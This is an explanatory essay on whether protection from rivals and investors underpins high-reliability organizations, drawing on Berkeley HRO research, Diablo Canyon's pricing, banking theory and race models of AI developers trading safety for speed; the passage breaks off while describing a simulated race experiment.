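# Insulation from Market Competition as a Precondition of Organizational High Reliability

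## What do "high reliability" and "insulation from competition" mean?

A high-reliability organization runs a hazardous technology for long periods with almost no catastrophic failures, and society holds it to that standard. The term comes from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that began in the mid-1980s to study how some dangerous operations avoid disaster. Todd La Porte, a political scientist, Karlene Roberts, a psychologist, and Gene Rochlin, a physicist, started the work, and the organizational theorist Karl Weick soon joined them. They studied the US air traffic control system, two US Navy aircraft carriers, and the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and these became the exemplars of high-reliability theory.

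None of the exemplars had to compete for customers. Air traffic control and the Navy were public bodies, and Pacific Gas and Electric was a regulated monopoly, a firm that has an exclusive territory and whose prices and permitted costs are set by a public regulator. This protection may have made their safety possible, may only have helped, or may have had nothing to do with it if the Berkeley group just happened to pick protected organizations. Access probably influenced the choice. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, La Porte, a former Marine Corps pilot, talked the team's way aboard the carriers.

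### The Berkeley definition

In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in technological systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and depend on each other so closely that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, her history of the field, that the Berkeley group's project began instead with "organizations with a disposition to fail" that had not failed.

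In 1990 she proposed identifying high-reliability organizations by counting the times an organization could have failed catastrophically but did not. If the count is in the tens of thousands, the organization counts as highly reliable. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) quotes this test in order to attack it.

The original definition required more than a good record. Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, insists that the group defined these organizations first by their dealings with the world around them. Society imposes a norm of failure-free operation on them, and because one bad enough error could finish the whole industry, they are not allowed to learn by trial and error as most organizations do. Rochlin's 1993 list of criteria, which Roberts reprints, also requires a high level of service,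 and the public will notice and criticize a drop in service as fast as a drop in safety. Grounding every aircraft would therefore be safe but would not count as high reliability.

Dulac and colleagues argue that almost any operating organization would pass the 1990 test. One can imagine a failure in every second of a hazardous operation, so an organization could pass and still kill people every day. Most countries would soon close an operator that could not pass, so there are hardly any low-reliability organizations for comparison. Dulac and colleagues prefer to measure accidents per unit of a given activity over a common period. By that measure, they say, landing on an aircraft carrier, a stock example of high reliability, is fairly dangerous. Their objection is a good one. Rochlin also disliked the label "high reliability" because it suggested an absolute standard, and he thought "reliability-seeking"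 might have been better. Where accident rates exist, they are more useful than the label for studying the effects of protection from competition, because researchers can check whether the rates rise or fall when an organization's circumstances change.

Later usage is looser. *High reliability organisations*, a review from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines these organisations by their almost error-free performance in conditions where errors could be catastrophic, and leaves out society's prohibition on failure.

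Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later summarized the findings as five habits of mind. Members are preoccupied with failure and treat a small fault as evidence about the whole system. They are reluctant to simplify. They stay sensitive to operations, meaning they watch what is happening on the front line. They are committed to resilience, so that they can contain errors that occur. Finally, they defer to expertise, so in an emergency the person who knows most makes the decision, regardless of rank.

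None of the five habits concerns money, and *High reliability organizations* (2019) notes that Weick and Sutcliffe leave out some factors that other treatments prioritize. But the habits take effort, and effort costs money. Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods, in *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience*, describe the theory as an account of the work that people at every level must do to keep operations safe. The early fieldwork also found many expensive measures. Roberts lists continuous training, backup systems and safety messages sent through several channels at once; the nuclear-powered carriers of the time used twenty different communication devices. Someone had to pay for these measures even in years when nothing went wrong.

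### Four kinds of protection

Insulation here means protection of an organization's income and survival from rivals, investors, or both. In everyday use, the word also covers protection from budget cuts and deadlines. Organizations often have some of these four protections without the others.

An organization is protected from rivals when none can take its customers or mission by being faster or cheaper. It is protected from investors when no owner can sell out or replace its managers to punish it for putting safety spending ahead of profit. It is protected from budget cuts when its safety spending survives a bad year or a change of government, and from deadlines when it can stop and wait if conditions look wrong. The table shows the usual case for four types of organization.

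| | From rivals | From investors | From budget cuts | From deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | Yes, in the commercial sense | Yes | No | Mostly in peacetime, not in war |
| Regulated utility | Yes, inside its territory | Partly: it has shareholders, but the regulator shapes their return | Partly: the regulator decides which costs customers bear | Partly: repairs can sometimes wait, supply cannot |
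| Start-up with patient owners | No | Yes, while the patience lasts | Only as far as the owners' money goes | Rarely, if rivals are close |
| Listed company | No | No | No | No |

NASA, the US space agency, shows why the columns need to be kept apart, because an agency can be wholly insulated from rivals and investors and still face schedule pressure. It had no shareholders, and in the Shuttle years no commercial rival was about to take over its human spaceflight programme. But the White House budget office pressed it to justify the Shuttle's cost. Dulac and colleagues cite an account in which more flights then brought in more funding, and the faster schedule left less time for maintenance and testing. Before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA employees received a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station. In *Moving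 Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues contrast the screensaver with management's assurances that safety came first.

The same point applies to the carriers when peacetime is compared with war. The Berkeley group studied them in peacetime, when a commander could delay or cancel flying in bad weather without serious consequences. In war the ship serves a larger plan, and speed may come before the crew's safety. Dulac and colleagues suspect that reliability then suffers, and they mention the grounding of the USS Enterprise and the USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner. This evidence is thin, since the Vincennes was a cruiser and they admit that they found no statistics comparing peace with war. But the argument doesn't depend on those statistics, because a navy loses its protection from deadlines when war breaks out, although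 it is still insulated from commercial rivals and investors.

### Slack, redundancy and production pressure

Protection matters to safety, if it does, because of what it allows an organization to do.

Slack is money, people or time beyond what normal output requires, which an organization can use for safety without endangering its survival. The cancelled training flight and the wide spacing that air traffic controllers keep between aircraft are both slack in the form of time. The spacing reduces how many planes can fly in the same airspace, but it gives a controller time to correct a mistake before it causes harm.

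Redundancy means duplicate equipment, staff or checks that take over when the first fails. On an aircraft carrier, at least three people share control over setting the arresting gear (the cables that stop a landing aircraft), and a senior officer oversees them. One person could do the job on an ordinary day. The others are there in case that person makes a mistake, but they look like waste to a firm short of cash.

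Leveson and colleagues give a reason to doubt that only a protected organization can afford to be safe. They argue that redundancy guards against the random failure of single parts but does little against a flaw in the design, and can even do harm. NASA's managers launched the shuttle Challenger in the cold in 1986 partly because they trusted a backup seal, and both seals failed in the cold. Leveson and colleagues consider backups among the most expensive and least effective ways to make a system safe, and argue that removing a hazard or simplifying a design usually costs less. If they are right, a poor organization with good engineers has more options than the carriers' crowded decks suggest. It would still need time to think the design through, and that time is also a form of slack.

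Production pressure is pressure to deliver more or sooner, whether it comes from a market, a budget or a political deadline. It reduces slack first. The maintenance window shrinks and the third checker moves to other work, but nothing goes wrong for a long while because slack is needed only on rare occasions.

### Three strengths of the claim

"High reliability depends on insulation" can mean three quite different things, and different evidence would sink each of them.

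If insulation is a *necessary condition*, no organization exposed to rivals and investors can be highly reliable. One clear counterexample would refute this claim, such as a firm that competed for customers, answered to shareholders, ran a hazardous technology for decades and almost never had a catastrophe. Airlines may be counterexamples, since Leveson and colleagues describe a "remarkably low accident rate" for commercial aircraft. A defender of the claim would answer that airlines fly through airspace that others control, under safety rules that also bind their competitors, so some of the reliability comes from bodies with no rivals. That reply is fair, but a defender who makes it concedes that a competitive firm can be reliable when something around it makes up for its lack of insulation.

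Read as a *sufficient condition*, the claim is that insulation by itself produces reliability. NASA was insulated from rivals and investors, yet it lost two shuttles and their crews. Bourrier notes that the Berkeley group never counted it as a high-reliability organization, and Boin and Schulman (2008), in *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture*, report that the board investigating the Columbia accident measured the agency against the high-reliability model and found that it fell short. Insulation from rivals and investors is therefore not sufficient. NASA's record doesn't settle whether all four protections together would be, because the agency was short of money and time.

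The weakest version of the claim is that insulation is an *enabling condition*, meaning that it makes reliability more likely. No single case can refute this, just as one healthy smoker doesn't refute the danger of smoking. Evidence against it would be a finding that, among many otherwise similar organizations, those exposed to rivals or investors have no more accidents than those protected from them.

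We can't tell from the exemplars which of these versions is right. Researchers picked them because they were safe, and Roberts concedes that most work in the field still selects cases by outcome. A sample without failures or competitive firms can't show what separates success from failure or what effect competition has. Leveson and colleagues point out that the exemplars also had other advantages: their technology changed slowly and their staff understood it almost completely, and the mission of air traffic control was largely safety itself. Any of these advantages might explain the exemplars' safety record without insulation.

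According to *What do we really know about HROs*, the studies also looked at each organization "at a single slice in time" and did not examine how it had become reliable. Roberts says that this took many years in every case. Protection might therefore matter much more for building reliability than for keeping it, or the reverse, and researchers visiting in the 1980s could not tell which.

### Why a before-and-after figure can mislead

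By the US Navy's own count, cited by Flight Safety Australia, 776 naval aircraft were destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. The Navy's habits and organization are not the only possible explanation for this fall of about 99 per cent. The totals don't account for how many aircraft the Navy had or how often they flew, and equipment changed too: carriers acquired angled decks, steam catapults and mirror landing systems. The Navy's insulation from commercial rivals and investors cannot explain the improvement, because it was as complete in 1954 as in 2015.

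A comparison-group study partly addresses this difficulty by comparing the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in a similar group that the event did not affect. Suppose an investment fund buys ten chemical plants, and serious leaks at those plants fall from 20 a year to 15. Over the same years, leaks at ten similar plants that kept their old owners fall from 20 a year to 10 because a better valve has come on the market. The purchased plants would also have reached 10 if they had kept pace, so the estimated effect of the sale is five extra leaks a year. A before-and-after comparison of the purchased plants alone would have suggested that the sale made them safer.

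The subtraction is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the sale. Nobody can check this assumption directly, but researchers make it more believable by showing that the two groups followed similar trends for years beforehand. The assumption fails if the fund chose plants that were already declining, or if another shock, such as a new local regulation, hit only one group.

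High reliability is also hard to measure because catastrophes are so rare that even a large study may contain none. Researchers therefore count smaller events, such as injuries or unplanned shutdowns, and hope that these rise and fall with the risk of disaster. They may often do so, but Leveson and colleagues warn against equating reliability with safety, since parts that all work as specified can still combine to cause an accident. They point out that reactors of the Chernobyl design have a calculated average of 10,000 years between failures.

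Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, compete with one another and depend on investors' money. Can they reach and maintain the reliability that the Berkeley group found in organizations with no rivals and no owners pressing for quick returns? If not, could binding rules, agreements among rivals or public ownership replace the protection they lack?

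## How protected were the organizations first studied?

The Berkeley researchers knew that the organizations they studied were well off. In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that the exemplars had "until recently" enjoyed relatively abundant resources, which let them put reliability ahead of short-term efficiency. They added that such organizations are deeply embedded in the public sector. In *Institutional Issues for Continued Space Exploration* (2006), La Porte wrote that Americans broadly agreed that failures in space were serious and the flights were worth having. He argued that this agreement had "until recently" helped NASA secure roughly enough money for preventing failure.

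If resources were already shrinking when the researchers arrived, they were observing reliability built up in richer years and couldn't know how long it would last with fewer resources. The organizations they studied also differed considerably in who paid them, who could replace them and who monitored them.

### Air traffic control

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a government agency, runs US air traffic control. Congress funded it from general taxes and taxes on air tickets and fuel, and airlines that disliked the service could not switch to another provider. The service was not always a public monopoly. Roberts recounts that in the 1930s the government encouraged airlines to set up control centres at five airports. The government took over the centres in 1936.

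The controllers' most valuable protection is probably their freedom to stop traffic. Schulman (2021), a political scientist who worked with the Berkeley group, describes how a controller who openly says "I find myself in unstudied conditions" can close off a sector of airspace. The closure delays airlines and passengers but doesn't reduce the FAA's income. A company that earned a fee for every flight it handled would lose money each time one of its controllers did this.

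The FAA had no rivals or shareholders, but that did not guarantee it enough experienced people. In August 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking controllers. This political decision removed a great deal of slack from the agency, and the system was still rebuilding its workforce when the researchers visited a few years later.

Many outsiders monitored the service. La Porte names members of Congress and the pilots who use it, and he notes that military liaison officers work permanently inside the control centres.

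### The carriers

Congress also paid for the USS Enterprise and the USS Carl Vinson, and no other operator could bid for their work. Inspectors checked the ships and their crews in stages as they prepared for combat. According to La Porte, a carrier's nuclear engineering officers had to report problems at once to both the captain and a central nuclear office at naval headquarters in Washington, so a captain in a hurry could not keep a reactor problem to himself.

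The carriers were short of the experience and stability that the other organizations considered essential. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, report that the utility and air traffic control both stressed long training, careful selection, stable teams and accumulated experience. A carrier's crew was young and largely inexperienced. Half the officers left every year, and the ship had to rebuild its working environment from scratch about every eighteen months. Flight operations at sea also had the greatest tension between safety and maximum efficiency of all the operations the researchers studied.

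So the carriers were reliable even though they lacked a settled, experienced workforce and were under heavy production pressure. They had a great many people, constant training and a budget that did not depend on customers. Their case suggests that one kind of slack can substitute for another, so a reliable organization may not need every kind.

### Pacific Gas and Electric

Unlike the other organizations first studied, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) had shareholders. It got its money from customers' bills, and its regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, set the prices.

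Accounts differ on which part of the company the group studied first. Roberts lists the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant among the original cases, but Bourrier says the group began with the departments that ran the grid and generated power, and added the nuclear plant later. The 1987 article supports Bourrier, since it describes the utility case as "utility grid management". The order matters because the commission later paid for the nuclear plant very differently from the rest of the company.

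The usual way was rate-of-return regulation, in which the regulator sets prices so that a monopoly recovers its approved costs and earns a set return on its approved capital. Each year's revenue comes from a simple formula:

Revenue = approved running costs + depreciation + (allowed rate of return × approved capital not yet paid back)

Suppose a utility spends $100 million on a backup system that will last 20 years, and the regulator allows a return of 10 per cent. In the first year customers pay $5 million towards the cost and $10 million as the return. In the second year $95 million is outstanding, so they pay $5 million plus $9.5 million. Over 20 years they pay $205 million.

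Whether shareholders gain depends on what return they could have earned elsewhere at similar risk. If it was also 10 per cent, they break even. If it was 8 per cent, the payments are worth about $113 million on the day the utility builds the system, and the shareholders are some $13 million better off. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out in 1962 that a regulated firm whose return exceeds what its shareholders could earn elsewhere has a reason to invest more than it needs to, and its customers pay too much as a result. But a spare transformer or a duplicate pump is the sort of thing such a firm will buy, whereas a company in a competitive market could not raise its price to cover a backup that its rivals had done without.

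Rate-of-return regulation has limits as a source of safety. The regulator has to accept the expense, and the formula does not favour safety equipment over any other equipment. Customers pay the utility a return on equipment, but they only cover an inspector's wages, and the utility keeps whatever it saves on staff between price reviews. It therefore has more reason to add a backup pump than another inspector. This is a weakness if Leveson and colleagues are right that backups are among the least effective ways to make a system safe.

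### Diablo Canyon after 1988

The two reactors at Diablo Canyon cost $5.5 billion, and under the usual formula PG&E would have asked its customers to pay all of it, plus a return. After years of dispute, a 1988 settlement instead tied the company's payment to the plant's output, starting at 7.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. "Consumers pay for the power--not for the power plant," said the state's attorney general, John Van de Kamp, in the Los Angeles Times' *Diablo Canyon Pact Calls for PG&E to Pay Full Cost*. He said that if the plant ran at average efficiency for its planned 30 years, PG&E would fail to recover about $2 billion of what it had spent.

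Investors in a regulated monopoly can evidently lose a lot of money. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Landmark Accord Reached on Diablo Electric Rates*, PG&E expected the settlement to wipe out nearly all its 1988 earnings and planned to cut its annual dividend from $1.92 a share to $1.40.

The new formula gave PG&E a strong reason to keep the reactors running. Each could generate about 1,100 megawatts, so shutting one down for a day cost the company roughly $2.1 million in revenue at the opening price. By 1994 the price had risen to 11.89 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a one-day shutdown cost about $3.1 million. The California Public Utilities Commission (1989) assumed that the plant would produce about as much for its size, in the long run, as other large American nuclear plants. PG&E could reduce its loss by beating that average.

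| | Usual rate-of-return formula | Diablo Canyon after 1988 | Firm in a competitive market |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new backup system | Customers repay it with a return, if the regulator approves | PG&E pays out of its revenue from output | The firm pays out of its sales |
| Ten more inspectors | Customers cover their wages | PG&E pays out of its revenue from output | The firm pays out of its sales |
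| One reactor stops for a day | The return on capital continues | PG&E loses $2 million to $3 million in revenue | The firm loses the day's sales |
| Customers' freedom to leave | None | None | Full |

PG&E's Diablo Canyon plant had a completely safe market, but it was still under pressure to produce, and its daily incentives were closer to those of a competitive firm than those of a traditional utility. According to a California Public Utilities Commission summary of the arrangement, customers had to take all of the plant's output, and the plant was exempt from the commission's reviews of whether its operations and costs were reasonable.

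Consumer groups complained at the time that the deal encouraged PG&E to run the plant at potentially dangerous levels, as the Los Angeles Times' *Plan to Recover Diablo Canyon Plant Costs OKd* reported. The California Public Utilities Commission (1989) later recalled that the effect of the new pricing on safety had been a major issue in the hearings. Representatives of residents of San Luis Obispo County, where the plant stands, presented extensive evidence on it. The commission still approved the deal and left the incentive in place, but the settlement created an independent safety committee to make sure that PG&E did not skimp on maintenance as it raised production. In 1997 the California Public Utilities Commission extended the committee's life indefinitely.

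The critics' argument is strongest when operators suspect a fault and must choose between shutting down to inspect it and continuing to run. In other situations the formula rewarded care. A broken reactor earned nothing, so PG&E had good reason to pay for maintenance that prevented long breakdowns, and a serious accident would have ended decades of income. Although the company was under pressure to produce, it also received a generous price for its power. When PG&E agreed in 1994 to lower that price, the head of the state's ratepayer advocates referred to "excessively high rates" (Los Angeles Times, 1994).

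Bourrier still counts Diablo Canyon as part of the original high-reliability sample. If the plant belongs there for the years after 1988, an organization can be highly reliable even when each day of shutdown costs it millions of dollars, at least if it has money, captive customers and close supervision. That counts against the view that high reliability requires freedom from production pressure, though it might still require protection from rivals.

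### Money from people who were afraid

The close supervision was part of the theory. La Porte set out the external conditions for high reliability in a 1996 article and again in his NASA chapter. A parent organization, such as a naval command or a utility's head office, must take a visible interest in reliability. Outside groups with a stake in it must keep up their pressure, and people and procedures must connect these groups with the operators. The outsiders also need credible, current information.

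His clearest example is the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which permanently stations two or three inspectors at every nuclear plant, with access to nearly all information and review meetings. Plants must also run regular emergency exercises in which local and state officials spend a day simulating an accident that might force them to evacuate the region. An operator that does badly can face heavy sanctions.

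For La Porte, watchers matter largely because they help secure money for safety. Highly reliable work costs more than ordinary work, and he thinks organizations find it hard to sustain without outside reinforcement. Aggressive, knowledgeable watchers make managers and regulators more likely to accept safety spending as legitimate and absorb its cost. On this account, abundant safety funding is partly an effect of scrutiny, and a monopoly with no watchers might spend its ample income on something else.

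Schulman traces this protection further back, to the public's dread of accidents such as a release of radiation or a collision between airliners. This steady dread has given the organizations that could cause such accidents "strong and stable financial, political and regulatory foundations." It allows managers to put avoiding catastrophe ahead of efficiency and even short-term service. He calls dread both a threat to these organizations and a resource for them.

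If Schulman is right, it is harder to credit protection for safety. Dread brings in money and supervision, but it also makes operators careful for reasons unrelated to money. People's fear of what the exemplars might do could therefore explain both their protection and their safety, even if the protection itself contributed little. People can also dread what a company with competitors might do. Schulman's examples include airline pilots who refuse to fly when they doubt the aircraft or the weather, and airlines compete for passengers.

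La Porte does not think public ownership cures short-sightedness. He observes that American government rarely plans budgets beyond the legislative cycle, much as a company focuses on its next profit report. But he also says private firms often have strong incentives to take short-term gains and put off the costs.

### What three successes can prove

The Berkeley group openly chose successful organizations to study. The summary of one of its grants, reproduced on Grantome, describes three organizations "whose performances often surpasses expectations for very reliable performance". According to Bourrier, this was deliberate; the researchers decided beforehand that an organization was highly reliable and never meant to test a large sample. This was a sensible way to learn how such organizations work, but it left no unprotected organization for comparison.

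The fact that the three organizations first studied were all protected is weak evidence that reliability depends on protection. If four in five American organizations running very dangerous technology in the 1980s were public bodies or regulated monopolies, and protection made no difference to safety, three safe organizations picked at random would all be protected about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). If only half were protected, the chance would drop to one in eight, and the result would be a little more surprising. Nobody can do this calculation with real figures. La Porte warns that his cases are not a systematic sample and that no one knows how many high-reliability organizations there are.

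The fieldwork was also poorly suited to answering questions about money. Roberts explains that the researchers studied parts of larger organizations, such as flight operations on a ship that also had to navigate, handle weapons and feed six thousand people. She adds that determining what the reliability of these parts contributed to the larger organizations was beyond the project's scope. The budget, however, comes from the larger organizations. The founders' remarks about abundant resources are the impressions of well-informed visitors, and nobody on the project measured how reliability changed with funding.

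Sociologists also argued over whether the researchers had grown too fond of the people they studied. Bourrier recounts that Perrow accused the group of "going native" and thought that closeness to the people they observed had affected their judgment. This was a fair worry because the group relied on long periods of observation, although the same method let them see ordinary working days that an accident investigator never sees.

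In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of how the US military handled its nuclear weapons during the Cold War, the political scientist Scott Sagan described a protected organization with a much more worrying history. The nuclear command had no commercial rivals or shareholders and had a great deal of money, but it also had some alarming near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive out to stop them. In 1979 the screens of the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had got into the live warning system.

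None of this ended in an accidental nuclear explosion or a war, but Sagan thought luck had played too large a part for defenders to count the command as another success. The command also lacked some of the conditions the exemplars had. Its crews had little protection from deadlines because they had to be ready to launch within minutes, and secrecy kept out most of the outside watchers on La Porte's list.

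The Berkeley group's reply dealt mainly with theory. Sagan had contrasted the group's "optimistic" view with Perrow's "pessimistic" one. La Porte answered in 1994 that the two views did not compete and that the group's research followed on from Perrow's, but Perrow disagreed. La Porte's answer, as Bourrier reports it, does not dispute the near misses. They are good evidence that a rich organization without rivals can come close to catastrophe, but we cannot tell from them whether the same command would have done worse with less money or with a competitor.

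## How can competition make an organization less safe, or safer?

The US nuclear command and the exemplar high-reliability organizations had no competitors, so evidence on how competition affects safety has to come from elsewhere. Economists have studied the question in banks, hospitals and mathematical models of races, and have found that competition can either reduce or improve safety. When a rival threatens a firm's income, the firm may spend either less or more on safety.

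### How competition can erode safety

The simplest way competition can make an organization less safe is by pushing it to cut costs. When a rival cuts its price, the firm must match it or lose customers. It looks for savings that customers won't notice, such as removing duplicate equipment and extra checkers. The firm saves money at once, but the accident that an extra checker would have prevented may be ten years away.

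Competition can also reduce the time a firm has for testing. If customers buy from whoever delivers first, every week of testing gives rivals a week to get ahead. So the firm shortens its tests, and more faults reach users. A rich firm can suffer from this as badly as a poor one, because hiring more testers doesn't always shorten a long test.

Competition can also make a firm less safe by reducing its future profits. A firm that expects decades of good income has a lot to lose from a disaster that closes it. Competition shrinks that income, which gives the firm less reason to be cautious.

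Much of the harm from an accident falls on people who are neither owners nor customers. A firm worth $1 billion that causes $20 billion of damage can pay for only a twentieth of it. This is true of monopolies too, but a monopoly whose managers want to protect the neighbours can afford to. In a competitive market, a firm that protected them would have higher costs than a rival that didn't.

### Banks with something to lose

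The argument about future profits comes from banking. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), Michael Keeley tried to explain why so many American banks failed in the 1980s. Deposit insurance had always given banks a reason to take risks, because the government insurer covered much of the loss. Keeley argued that banks took fewer risks while limits on competition made their licences valuable, and more once deregulation reduced that value.

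Suppose a bank can make a bet with an even chance of earning its shareholders $30 million or bankrupting the bank. If the bank fails, the shareholders lose the $10 million they invested, and the insurer repays the depositors. On average, the bet gains the shareholders $10 million (half of 30 minus half of 10). But if protection from rivals makes the bank's future profits worth $50 million, failure costs the shareholders $60 million, and the bet loses them $15 million on average.

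Keeley found that banks with a high market value relative to their assets held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought they were safer. This fits his argument, but a well-run bank would probably have both a high market value and a low risk of failure even without protection from competition.

John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló challenged the theory in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005). They pointed out that a bank with few rivals charges more for its loans. Higher repayments give borrowers a reason to try riskier projects, and more of them default, so a protected bank can end up with worse loans even if its own managers are cautious. David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo replied in 2010 that cheaper loans also bring in less income from the borrowers who do repay, which leaves the bank with less to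 cover its losses. In their model, the risk of bank failure typically falls as the first few competitors enter and then rises as more arrive.

Keeley's argument also requires that failure end the protection. Congress would not close the air traffic control system after a collision, and customers can't do without their electricity company. These organizations may have less to fear from a disaster than a bank does, however valuable their monopoly is.

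### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned the argument about speed into a mathematical race model in which rivals gain speed by giving up safety and the first to finish takes most of the reward. They had the first powerful AI in mind, but the mathematics is not specific to AI.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. That team's project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity. At 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

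Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. Its expected reward is then *s* − *Δ*. If it stays behind, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking pays whenever *s* is greater than *Δ*/*e*, so the safest choice that still keeps the leader in front is

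*s* = *Δ*/*e*, or 1 if the gap is larger than *e*.

If enmity is 0.5 and the gap is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. If the gap narrows to 0.1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. When the teams are level, the leader takes no precautions.

More teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. The table shows the results of Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for races with enmity 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1.

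| Teams | Average gap between the top two | Risk of disaster if teams know all capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if none knows any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 42% | 56% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 53% | 63% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 67% | 72% | 60% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 82% | 83% | 80% |

Adding teams doesn't always increase the risk. If capability matters much more than risk-taking (a maximum capability of 5 instead of 1) and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

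The model assumes the result that matters most to high-reliability theory, which is that a team with no rivals would always choose complete safety. In the model, the only benefit of cutting safety is speed, which is useless without a race. But NASA had no rival racing it to complete the International Space Station, and its managers still pushed staff to meet the deadline. The model leaves out budget offices, political deadlines and managers who misjudge risks, so it can show how rivalry adds danger but not how safe an organization would be without rivals. It also lets each team choose only once.

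### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes a different form of the same trade-off, in which firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe but delays the result.

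In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value of reaching AGI changes from positive to negative for a firm, but the firms race anyway.

Racing to build AGI can be rational even for a firm that expects winning to leave it worse off, because a catastrophe would hurt the firm whether or not it had taken part, as Dziuda explains in the account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita teach. Suppose two firms are evenly matched, the winner gains 100 if there is no catastrophe, every firm loses 300 if there is one, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent whoever wins. The winner's expected payoff is then 70 − 90 = −20. A firm that drops out while its rival continues expects −90.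 A firm that stays in has an even chance of winning, so it expects 35 − 90 = −55. Both firms therefore race, though both would be better off if neither did.

The finding about resources matters most for the Berkeley group's organizations, which had plenty of them. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. UChicago Harris reports that with few competitors, extra resources may make the outcome safer because firms can spend more on safety as well as on capability, but in a crowded race they make it more dangerous. So extra resources may protect people only when an organization is also somewhat insulated from rivals.

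Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that mergers, rules on resources, a cautious public project, and credible commitments to go slower can help in some circumstances. If one firm can convince the others that it will be careful, they should slow down too. The result on the number of firms therefore depends on firms being unable to make such commitments. It also depends on a large advantage to being first, which the model assumes.

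### Rivals who can watch and respond

Real competitors adjust their level of care over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and each can see how far the other has got. Safety research advances at its own fixed rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end all their profits.

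The firms race if this risk is low. If it is high enough, steady racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can keep to a pace that safety research can match, without any contract or regulator. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, so two identical industries might behave differently.

Suppose, as a simple case, that the firms' profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both race and by 4 per cent if both keep pace with safety research. Slowing down together lowers growth by 6 percentage points, so if racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both are better off slowing down when that risk is above about 6 per cent a year. Even then, each firm may be tempted to pull ahead, and both may end up racing.

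In the older race model, secrecy can raise or lower the danger. The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, even its own, but in the table above the risk is higher when each team knows only its own capability than when all capabilities are known. Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. Their newer model is closer to how companies behave over several years, but its firms hold back only to protect their own profits, so a disaster that killed strangers and left both firms in business would not slow them down.

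### What people did in a simulated race

Experts take the danger of racing seriously. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 over several rounds in which they saw each other's reasons. The experts estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that competitive dynamics in AI would cause catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies added no further safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical safeguards, they no longer rated the risk above 10 per cent. These estimates are opinions, and the experts had no completed race of this kind to base them on.

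In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which advanced their company one step, or unsafe development, which advanced it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a one-in-five chance of ending it. The player who had gone furthest received 100 points, or each received 50 if they tied. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything. The chance of this was the maximum risk, set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development.

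These rules made a little carelessness very attractive. In a nine-round game, two players who were always safe would tie and receive 59 points each. If one of them chose unsafe development just once, that player would win outright and, even with the 90 per cent maximum, would have only a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. That player's expected reward would be about 99 points.

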